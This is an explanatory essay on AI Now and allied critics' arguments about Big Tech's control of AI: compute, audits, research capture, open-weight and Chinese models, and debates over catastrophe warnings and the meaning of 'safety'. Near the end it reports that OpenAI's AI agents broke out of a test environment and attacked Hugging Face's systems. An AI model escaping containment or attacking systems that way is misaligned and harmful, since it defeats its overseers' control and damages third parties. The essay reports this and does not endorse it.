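# AI Now and allied critics on concentrated corporate power over AI

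## What do AI Now and its allies say about who controls AI?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organization in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and argues for tighter public control of the companies that build it. Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, and the scholar Kate Crawford founded it in 2017. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, took on several AI Now members as advisers to the chair's office. They were in their last month there when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

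AI Now's central claim, which academics such as David Gray Widder share, is that a few companies own the resources AI depends on and that this ownership gives them power well beyond the market. These Big Tech companies, usually Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, are incumbents, meaning they already hold leading positions in their markets. The resources they own include compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models.

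The critics also use "capture" in two senses. Regulatory capture happens when an industry makes public rules, or the people who write them, serve its own interests. Research capture happens when those who supply researchers with money, data or compute shape what the researchers study or say.

### Three advantages

In *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West made the economic case in April 2023, little more than four months after ChatGPT's release. Both had come to the report from the FTC. Under the heading "There is no AI without Big Tech", the AI Now Institute sorted the companies' strengths into three advantages.

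Firms that observe the most behavior have the data advantage. A company that sees what people search for, buy and click has a head start in consumer AI products, and it can buy other firms to see more. The computing advantage comes from the cost of training and running large models, which takes scarce chips, well-placed data centers and engineers with the rare skill to use them efficiently. These requirements favor large firms, and only a handful of companies run their own infrastructure. The geopolitical advantage arises when officials describe AI as a race between the United States and China. They then start to treat the companies as national assets, and a regulator who wants to weaken Google seems to be weakening the country.

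Of these advantages, data seems to have held up least well, at least for the most capable general models. In *The steep cost of capture*, a blog post that borrows its title from an essay by Whittaker, the software engineer Akshay Shah (2025) points out that such models plainly do not require decades of proprietary data. He had in mind OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no such archive when they started. But Kak and Myers West were writing about consumer products, where a company that already holds someone's email and calendar may still have an edge.

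Rivalry with China can also be an argument against concentration. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded in 2021 that consolidation in the AI industry "threatens U.S. technological competitiveness", a line that appears in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Whether the rivalry favors incumbents depends on whether officials think a few giants or many competitors would win the race.

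That leaves compute, on which most of the weight rests.

### Startups on the hull

If access to compute limits who can build AI, the existence of many AI startups is weak evidence of competition. The AI Now Institute described these startups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rent servers from the large companies and usually compete with one another to be bought by one. The large companies can also put pressure on the startups that depend on them. The report's example is Microsoft, which had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who used it to build rivals to Microsoft's own AI search.

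Shah thinks OpenAI and Anthropic undermine this picture. The product that most people associate with language models is ChatGPT, which comes from neither Google nor Amazon. Shah argues that the barriers to entry, though high in absolute terms, are modest relative to the size of the market and of today's venture funds. Shah sees the boom as old and new firms competing to commercialize an expensive technology, which is how capitalist economies have usually paid for such technologies.

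The financing of OpenAI and Anthropic supports about half of that reply. Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024, and Google also held a stake. A year later, Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them. Venture funds contributed to both companies, but much of the money and nearly all of the computing hardware came from large technology companies.

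These companies could choose their suppliers, however. In the same restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business, and within days OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. A customer with several rival suppliers can bargain, and suppliers that have built data centers for one customer need that customer to survive. Neither company had sold itself to a larger one. "Dependent" was a good description of AI startups in 2023 and is still a fair one, but "competing for a buyer" was a poor forecast for the startups that mattered most.

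This does not make the market open. If OpenAI and Anthropic are now independent powers, the number of companies that control frontier AI has grown from about five to seven or eight, counting Nvidia, and the newcomers got there with the incumbents' capital. The 2023 report's doubts about claims of "openness" in AI rest on the same reasoning, since even a model that anyone may use needs hardware that few can afford.

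### Why the report wants fewer audits

Kak and Myers West set out four strategic priorities for campaigners and regulators. First, companies should have to show that their products do no harm, instead of leaving the public to find the harm afterwards. Second, policymakers should stop treating privacy, competition and labor as separate subjects, because companies profit from the gaps. The AI Now Institute's example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit tracking by outside firms that, in the institute's view, would have strengthened Google's own data collection while depriving its competitors of data. Third, campaigners should notice when an industry adopts a reform to weaken it, and change course. Fourth, they should look beyond legislation to worker organizing and shareholder pressure. Kak and Myers West praise the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of nuns, for using shareholder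 proposals to challenge Microsoft over surveillance technology.

Given the warning about hollowed-out reforms, Kak and Myers West recommended that governments stop treating audits as the main response to harmful AI. An audit examines an AI system for faults such as racial bias. Companies carry out some audits themselves and hire contractors for others. Journalists and academics also audit systems without a contract, and the AI Now Institute credits them with exposing real harm in facial recognition and predictive policing.

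AI Now objects that audits are procedural, requiring inspection and paperwork, whereas a bright-line rule forbids or requires something outright, without case-by-case weighing. A rich company can pay for the paperwork and keep selling its product, but a ban stops the sale. The institute adds that nobody had settled what auditors should measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act asks large platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which leaves auditors wide discretion to look where the client has least to fear. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any template.

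The institute was less critical of inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's ranking algorithm. In that case, inspectors checked whether the company had broken a clear legal standard. Most of the institute's criticism therefore applies to audits used in place of rules, rather than audits that enforce them.

The report's main example is a law on government use of facial recognition that Washington State passed in 2020 with Microsoft's support, when many advocates wanted a ban on police use. The AI Now Institute says the law prescribed audits and stakeholder engagement, "a significantly weaker stance" than a ban. The ACLU of Washington raised similar objections in its *Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations*, saying that the law let the government keep using racially biased technology and that the governor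 had vetoed a working group that would have included affected communities.

The law was tougher than that summary suggests. According to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*, agencies must give notice, hold at least three community meetings and publish a civil liberties assessment before they deploy the technology, and vendors must permit independent tests for accuracy and bias. Beyond these procedures, the law limits what police may do by requiring a warrant or court order except in an emergency. Microsoft's influence is easy to see, since the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. It is harder to establish that the bill took the place of a ban, because that would require showing that a ban could have passed.

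The institute has a related worry about laws that give researchers access to company data, because they make the company a gatekeeper. The company can define "researcher" narrowly or claim that a request is too burdensome. If it can review findings before publication, it can keep them from the public by claiming that they contain trade secrets. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Outside examiners who depend on a company's permission can lose it, a point Whittaker had already extended to academic research as a whole.

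### From compute to silence

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the advances that made AI famous in the 2010s were "primarily the product of significantly concentrated data and compute resources" rather than fundamental breakthroughs in technique. She started with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won a major competition in 2012 by running decades-old neural-network methods on far more data and faster chips.

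A few companies held those resources, so the turn to this kind of AI put them at the center of the field. University researchers who wanted to take part then needed the companies' resources. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, Whittaker's examples of the resulting ties include industry-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus and a partnership in which Amazon and the US National Science Foundation funded research on fairness.

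A researcher who depends on a company for computing time has a reason to avoid offending it, and so do that researcher's department and co-authors. Whittaker thought the companies also managed dissent more subtly, by funding their weakest critics and by promoting technical remedies such as "AI bias bounties", which pay outsiders to find bias the way software firms pay for bug reports. Such schemes treat discrimination as faulty code and make engineers the judges of it. She mainly asked scholars to be candid about their own compromises, which she expected to be uncomfortable among colleagues, and to organize to protect people who speak up.

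The first step of the argument is the weakest, because new ideas mattered too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Shah adds that there is nothing suspect about progress through scale, and cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods running on more computing power keep beating clever hand-built ones. The rest of the argument still holds, because it only requires compute to be necessary, though Whittaker claimed more than that. Google researchers invented the transformer, and an academic with a better idea still needs machines to test it on.

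Part of her evidence for the last step came from history. During the Cold War the US military paid for much of American science, and she argued that it used this position to steer research and punish dissenters. One news story she cites, from May 1986, is about Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, who had told senators that he did not want department money going to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research. Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* gives a fuller account. Hicks was angriest at computer scientists who took Pentagon funds while doubting that anyone could write the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program known as "Star Wars". He told an interviewer that it was a free country, but "I'm also free not to give the money."

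The physicist Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society, called the suggestion chilling and noted that the department controlled about three-fourths of that year's federally supported research and development. A senator demanded that Hicks resign. Hicks retreated, saying the view was his own and the Pentagon applied no political tests. He soon announced his departure, though he had also just lost a fight over a bigger job. The episode is good evidence that a dominant funder can threaten critics in public, but it does little to show that the threat worked, since *Physics Today* reported no grant that Hicks had cut.

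Whittaker also cites a case that went further. *Star Wars whistleblower loses his security clearance* (Lardner, 1992) reported that the Army took away the clearance of Aldric Saucier, a Pentagon scientist and critic of the same program, on charges that he had lied about his academic credentials for 23 years. In the best-known recent case, Google forced out Timnit Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models, though Google said it had accepted her resignation. But Saucier worked for the government and Gebru for Google, and employers can punish employees more easily than funders can punish professors.

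Hicks answered to Congress, but a company that quietly declines to renew a critic's computing credits does not, and this difference between the two eras helps Whittaker's case. The comparison still appeals to people who study the industry. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) lists themes from a history of nuclear-age science that could easily apply to AI policy in 2026, including scientists who conceal their consulting for industry while seeking influence in government and universities. The list shows only resemblances, and Whittaker cites an earlier call by Matias for industry-independent research.

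### How much research does industry pay for?

Corporations clearly have a presence in AI research, though its extent is hard to measure. Among the influential machine-learning papers analyzed in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the share with corporate ties, through an author's employer or through funding, rose from 43 percent in 2008–09 to 79 percent in 2018–19. Industry also produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to a Stanford count cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

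Industry's share is much smaller when measured by funding alone. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined the funding acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry-funded papers made up less than 2 percent in 2015, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year of their data. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022, five times industry's share. The method gives a lower bound because a paper by Google's own staff need not acknowledge Google as a funder, which probably explains much of the gap from 79 percent.

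Twelve percent of industry-funded papers met the study's threshold for high citation, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite other industry-funded work, but only about 2 percent more often than other papers did, which is weak evidence of an echo chamber.

The newest study, *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), comes closest to Whittaker's mechanism and cites her in its review of earlier work. It covers 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 large AI models. For each paper, it records who funded the work and whether the paper only mentioned a model, used it unchanged, or extended it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular use). It also records whether the model was open-weight, meaning that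 anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

Only 2.6 percent of the papers had private funding alone, and 12.2 percent had both private and public funding. "Private" here includes philanthropic foundations, and 44 percent of papers had no funding statement. So companies do not fund most science that involves AI. The kind of support seems to matter more than the amount. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies (vouchers for computing time or model access) were less likely to use open-weight models and no more likely to engage deeply with AI. Papers with donated hardware or time on shared supercomputers were more likely to extend models and to use open ones. In poorer countries, the share of engaged papers that relied on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 to 10 percent.

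These associations may not be causal, since scientists who already wanted a closed model may have applied for the credits that pay for it. Even so, the hardware result bears on a disagreement about remedies. Whittaker saw no plausible way to build a national research computing system outside the tech industry, and the AI Now Institute, in a comment to the US government on plans for one, doubted that it could avoid entrenching corporate control. If having their own machines leads scientists to choose more open models, publicly provided computing could reduce dependence on the industry somewhat, even when the machines use Nvidia chips.

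Defenders of industry funding reply to such figures that a study's findings aren't wrong just because of who paid for it. Company money may even improve research. A 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, cited in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023), found that industry-funded academics published more and could pursue more novel topics. Ahmed and Wahed, in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), documented the growing corporate presence at AI conferences but allowed that companies and universities might settle into a useful division of labor.

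The reply is right about findings but misses a good part of the charge. Whittaker was at least as concerned with which questions researchers ask, and a field can neglect a subject without publishing false results. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* offers some evidence of such neglect, noting that corporate research on AI safety focuses on pre-release work such as testing more than on problems like bias once people are using a model. Medicine has better evidence than AI on whether money changes conclusions. Reviewers have compared company-sponsored drug trials with independent ones and found that the sponsored trials more often favor the sponsor's product. In AI, Gnewuch and Ruas counted citations, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan recorded which models scientists chose, but neither pair compared what funded and unfunded researchers concluded about the same system.

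## Do freely downloadable AI models loosen the largest companies' hold?

In July 2023 Meta released a language model, LLaMA-2, for anyone to download, and called it open source. A month later, in *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argued that such releases do little to spread power and may concentrate it further. Their argument counters the expectation that if a few companies are powerful because they own what everyone else needs, they will lose some of that power by giving some of those resources away.

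They wrote in response to a lobbying campaign. As the European Union drafted its AI Act, companies including Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, complained that the law would stifle open-source AI. It seemed odd for these companies to defend open-source AI, which was supposed to threaten them.

People who call an AI system open may mean that it is transparent, reusable or extensible. Outsiders can inspect a transparent system's code, documentation and data. A reusable system has a license that lets others use its code or data for their own purposes. An extensible system lets others build on the finished model, usually by fine-tuning it. Widder and colleagues complain that a company can offer very little of any of these and still advertise its system as open.

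They compare LLaMA-2 with GPT-Neo, a language model from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Anyone could download LLaMA-2's weights, or trained parameters, and fine-tune them. But Meta wrote its own license, which among other things required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said LLaMA-2 did not qualify. Meta also disclosed little about the training data. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under a standard open-source license, with its weights, a detailed account of the training, and the data, a public collection of 22 smaller datasets called the Pile. GPT-Neo was more open than LLaMA-2 but far smaller, and EleutherAI depended on donations and sponsorship from firms that included Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

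### What a company can give away

Some parts of an AI system are easy to give away because copying them costs almost nothing. Development frameworks, the code libraries programmers use to build models, are nearly all open. The two dominant ones in 2023, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google, which still paid for them and employed many of the people who maintained them. A trained model is also easy to copy because it is a file of numbers. Whoever downloads it benefits from an expensive training run for free, but also inherits its makers' choices about what to train it on and how it should behave. Fine-tuning can adjust some of those choices, but it falls far short of building a model from scratch.

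Good training data is harder to obtain. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is free, but raw web text makes poor training material. The international research project that built BLOOM, an open model, assembled 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand.

Widder and colleagues treat the human labor involved in training a model as a separate component. People label data, rank a model's answers to teach it which to prefer, and read violent or abusive text so that it learns not to produce any. OpenAI used a contractor to have low-paid workers in Kenya do some of this. Few developers publish the results of such work, and a competitor training a different model must pay for much of it again.

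Nobody can open compute in the same way, since two developers can't use the same chip at once. Models also need chips after training, every time they answer. One analyst's rough guess in early 2023 was that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. Running costs were also a problem for Alpaca, a much smaller model that Stanford researchers built and that could run on a single laptop. They took down its public demonstration partly because it cost too much to keep running and partly because the model made things up.

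BLOOM is a partial exception, because its makers trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. Widder and colleagues call it the exception that proves the rule. It could equally show that a government can reduce developers' dependence on large companies by paying for a supercomputer, although the finished model ran on Amazon's cloud.

### Why companies give it away

The history of open-source software helps explain why companies release AI models for free. In 1999 IBM put $1 billion into Linux, the free operating system, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google bought Android in 2005 and released it as open source two years later. The free code made it easier for developers to write Android apps, and the apps attracted buyers, but it did not make it easier to start a third phone operating system. By 2022 the UK's competition authority had concluded that Google and Apple had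 an effective duopoly.

In 2019 Amazon launched its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, as a paid service on its cloud, earning money from a product that other people had designed and tested. Meta gains from PyTorch because outside researchers who use it produce work that fits easily into Meta's own products, as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2023. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked that year, a Google engineer wrote in a memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", since outsiders were improving a design that Meta owned.

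Android shows a company using an open release to entrench itself, but IBM's money hurt Microsoft, then the most powerful software company. MongoDB was itself a business, and it had tightened its license in 2018 to stop cloud companies from reselling its work. The history supports the claim that large companies are good at profiting from openness. It gives less support to the idea that openness protects whichever company is dominant, because a company can also use an open product to undercut a rival that charges for a closed one.

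### Who checks the code?

Supporters of open AI also say it is safer, because anyone can look for faults. Widder and colleagues agree in general, but point out that faults are found only if someone looks for them. Their example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that could let attackers read passwords and other private data. OpenSSL helped secure two-thirds of the world's websites on a budget of $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed for about two years, until 2014. Afterwards Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others each gave $300,000 to an initiative to maintain the software. AI models are harder to check than OpenSSL, since nobody can tell from the code and documentation alone how a model will behave.

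Openness helped expose the Heartbleed bug, because one of the people who found it was reading the code. But he worked for Google, which could afford to pay someone to read it, so the episode still fits the critics' argument fairly well.

Widder and colleagues are less persuasive on the opposite worry, that open models put dangerous tools in the wrong hands. They accept that the worry is justified, but ask why renting a similar model from Microsoft or Google through a cloud contract is any safer. A reasonable answer is that a cloud provider can watch for misuse, close an account or repair a safeguard, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that a user could strip the safeguards from the newest model of the Chinese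 developer Zhipu for a few thousand dollars in compute. The cloud is safer in this way only if the provider actually watches for misuse. Widder and colleagues also argue that a concentrated market has dangers of its own, and this holds even if cloud access is safer. A few rivals may race to release products before testing them properly, and when everyone relies on the same few models, a single flaw affects everyone.

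They take no position on whether openness is good or bad overall. They say the fullest kind of openness is necessary but not sufficient for wider access to AI. In a footnote, they add that more than one of them doubts AI can ever become democratic.

### The Chinese models

When Widder and colleagues first published their paper, the best-known downloadable models came from Meta, so open AI could easily be seen as another Big Tech product. The revised version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, appeared in *Nature* in November 2024 and still argued that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that rivaled the best American systems. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have also released strong open-weight models. None of these companies is an American Big Tech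 company, so their models test the thesis much better than Meta's LLaMA-2 does.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reported on November 20, 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found American startups and Fortune 500 companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The chairs examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

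The Indian news agency IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Three companies are a small sample, and the chairs were arguing for restrictions. But if users pay the developers nothing, spending figures will miss much of the use, so actual use could be larger than anyone has measured.

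Low prices are weak evidence that Chinese developers can build models more cheaply. Airbnb publicly described Qwen as "fast and cheap", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. However, the House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidized compute. It also cites federal investigations that found major developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, the Chinese state is covering part of the price, and these products owe some of their quality to the closed models they compete with.

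Chinese models still trail the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary. Testifying to Congress in April, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The House chairs argue that nobody can still assume a safe six-month gap in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. As evidence, they cite an American developer's report from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than Epoch AI's average. A six-month-old model is usually good enough for tasks such as summarizing support calls.

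### Has the hold loosened?

There is a good case that these models have broken part of the incumbents' hold. Widder and colleagues wrote that, with few exceptions, only a few large tech corporations could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not giants, but both have built models that American companies choose over American ones. They did this under US export controls on advanced chips, and although scarce compute slowed them down, it did not shut them out. *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, in The News, quotes a US congressional commission as saying that China's open ecosystem lets it "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

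A customer who downloads a model also gains some independence from its developer. The developer can change the terms for later versions, but the copy on the customer's server keeps working. DoorDash told the committees that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost at once. This is hard to reconcile with the chairs' fear of lasting dependence, or with the hopes for "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" that they quote from researchers at a Chinese state academy.

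Customers who want the next version of a model still have to accept its terms. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as Meta's license did in 2023, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Alibaba is itself a giant, and its large cloud business gains when developers get used to its Qwen models.

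China may also gain data from open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in Chinese factories and logistics, and that the resulting data could build advantages American companies cannot easily copy. This is another case of the data advantage, but it applies much less to Chinese models used abroad, since a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's American servers need not send Alibaba anything.

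The thesis of *Open (For Business)* holds up best on compute. DoorDash paid nothing for its 25 model families, and the committees counted them by what they cost to run. The money spent on running them goes to whoever supplies the servers and chips. Companies that mainly sell access to closed models, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore have the most to lose from free models. Amazon and Microsoft can rent out servers whichever model a customer prefers, and Nvidia can sell the chips. The effect resembles IBM's investment in Linux, which cut the price of what a rival was selling and left IBM free to sell everything that went with it. On balance, Chinese models seem to have loosened the hold of companies that sell models but done little to weaken the hold of those that own the machines, some of which may even gain.

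### Judging openness part by part

A single label such as "open" hides most of these differences. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) examined 98 concepts of openness from across academic disciplines and concluded that discussions of AI rely too heavily on the one from software. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires developers to release code, parameters and information about the training data, but critics object that it does not require the data itself.

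In *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law review article circulated in August 2025, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) propose judging each component of an AI system separately. Their seven components are compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, and human labor. For each one, policymakers would ask how open it is and how more openness would affect safety, innovation, democratic control and national security.

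The scheme describes the Chinese models more clearly than the label does. DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of R1 and Qwen3 under permissive licenses, which allow more than Meta's license for Llama 4 does. But all three developers kept their training data and training code private. People can therefore do more with R1 than with LLaMA-2, but they can't learn any more about its data. A permissive license can even make a product less transparent to its buyers. Anysphere built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model.

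The scheme cannot settle the hardest disputes, because releasing weights may both help innovation and harm safety, and someone still has to choose between them. But it can help show when a rule targets the wrong component. For example, Nobel and colleagues criticize the EU's AI Act for going easier on models with public weights without requiring openness about the datasets. In 2023, the computer scientist Zeerak Talat raised a different objection, that such exemptions could leave a small firm that fine-tunes a model with legal duties that the model's much larger developer escapes.

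Nobel and colleagues take a position on compute close to AI Now's. They want the US government to run its own supercomputer for researchers, and they warn against a subsidy program that passes public money to the existing cloud companies. The American pilot for a national research computing system began in 2024 with 25 private partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

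## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from corporate power?

AI Now and its allies distrust much AI safety discourse, the public argument about severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and extinction. Their distraction claim is that fear of a future catastrophe takes attention from the harm AI does now and from the companies responsible. Their advertising claim is that when a company calls its product dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning might help sell a product without making anyone forget about biased hiring software, and a sincere warning from someone who lost their job for giving it could still push other subjects out of the news.

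In its 2023 report, the AI Now Institute made the distraction claim only in passing, complaining that a surge of hype was drawing energy toward "far-off hypotheticals". The complaint covered excited talk about progress as well as fear. Whittaker, by then president of the messaging app Signal, was blunter in criticizing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When a CNN interviewer asked him about Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020, Hinton replied that concerns like hers were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Whittaker told *Fast Company* that Hinton had not shown up when Gebru and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. She also found it stunning that anyone would deny that harms already falling on Black people,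 women, disabled people and insecure workers were existential.

Hinton and Whittaker were partly answering different questions. Hinton was comparing the worst things AI could do, while Whittaker was asking whom it already hurts and who had stood up to Google. At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Whittaker called such talk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve.

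Few people who made this claim explained how warnings of catastrophe would draw attention away from other issues. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* was an exception. It pointed out that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish which topics would lose attention. News about extinction might displace news about biased software or about something unrelated to AI, or it might make readers more curious about everything AI does.

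### Danger as a selling point

Widder and colleagues illustrated the claim that such warnings work as advertising with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, then released it in stages, finishing in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but the warning made it famous. OpenAI had little to sell in February, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. The timing fits the claim, but this doesn't prove that the warning brought in the money or that OpenAI meant it to.

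The claim became prominent again in September 2026. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) noted that the warnings had returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

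Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make two objections in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. First, tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products, which suggests that talk of danger doesn't help sales. Second, although funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than talk of extinction does. The first objection is weaker because being deadly only makes a cigarette a worse product, whereas an AI system would have to be extraordinarily capable to take over the world.

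Executives have since gone beyond warnings and called for a slowdown. According to the timeline in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in mid-September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. A company that only wanted to impress investors before a share sale would be unlikely to tell them that its product should improve more slowly. But executives give up little by endorsing a slowdown until a company actually slows down, and Millar finds their statements full of contradictions.

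### The engineers' meaning of safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, and Myers West focused on how the word "safety" is used rather than on where attention goes. They accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of taking over the word while dropping the standards that came with it.

In established safety engineering, someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in ordinary life. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a particular system, used in a particular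 setting, is acceptably safe. Some thresholds are numerical. Protective systems are rated on four "safety integrity levels", which range from the strictest, where a system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, to the loosest, where it may fail up to once in ten.

Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in AI companies' own frameworks. They say Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas a safety case should show that a system meets a target derived from a risk threshold society has accepted. Other proposals would have a developer argue that its model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack that tests whether an organization notices and responds, while AI developers use the word for prompting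 a model to see if it produces something harmful. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that officials will approve AI for military use because the paperwork sounds like the kind they already trust.

This complaint is more precise than the one about ghost stories, and its point about missing numbers is hard to answer. A defender could say that nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a general-purpose model will deceive its operators. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that in that case nobody should install it in a weapons system, and that engineers can only judge safety for a specific use anyway.

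They are less convincing about who is to blame. They treat US Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future as a result of the new meaning of "safety", but a politician who wanted faster AI development might have said it whatever the word meant. They also describe "AI safety" proponents as working to speed up AI's adoption in defense. This fits some companies but not, for instance, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has warned of human extinction from AI and campaigned for years against autonomous weapons.

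### AI Now in autumn 2026

Khlaaf and Myers West had dismissed many loss-of-control scenarios as speculative. In July 2026, as Millar recounts, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a secure test environment over several months and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. AI Now treated this as an engineering failure. According to its *Press* page, AI Now researcher Boyan Milanov told the *New York Times* in October that AI companies were to blame for failing to apply standard cybersecurity protocols. That can be true even if the agents behaved just as safety researchers had feared, but the incident makes it harder to call all loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical.

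The institute maintained its position in two published roundtables. In the *New York Times* on October 26, Kate Brennan, a senior director at AI Now, steered a discussion of rules for AI companies from abstract risk to harms the companies already cause, according to the institute's summary. In *WIRED* on November 10, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended established risk assessment methods.

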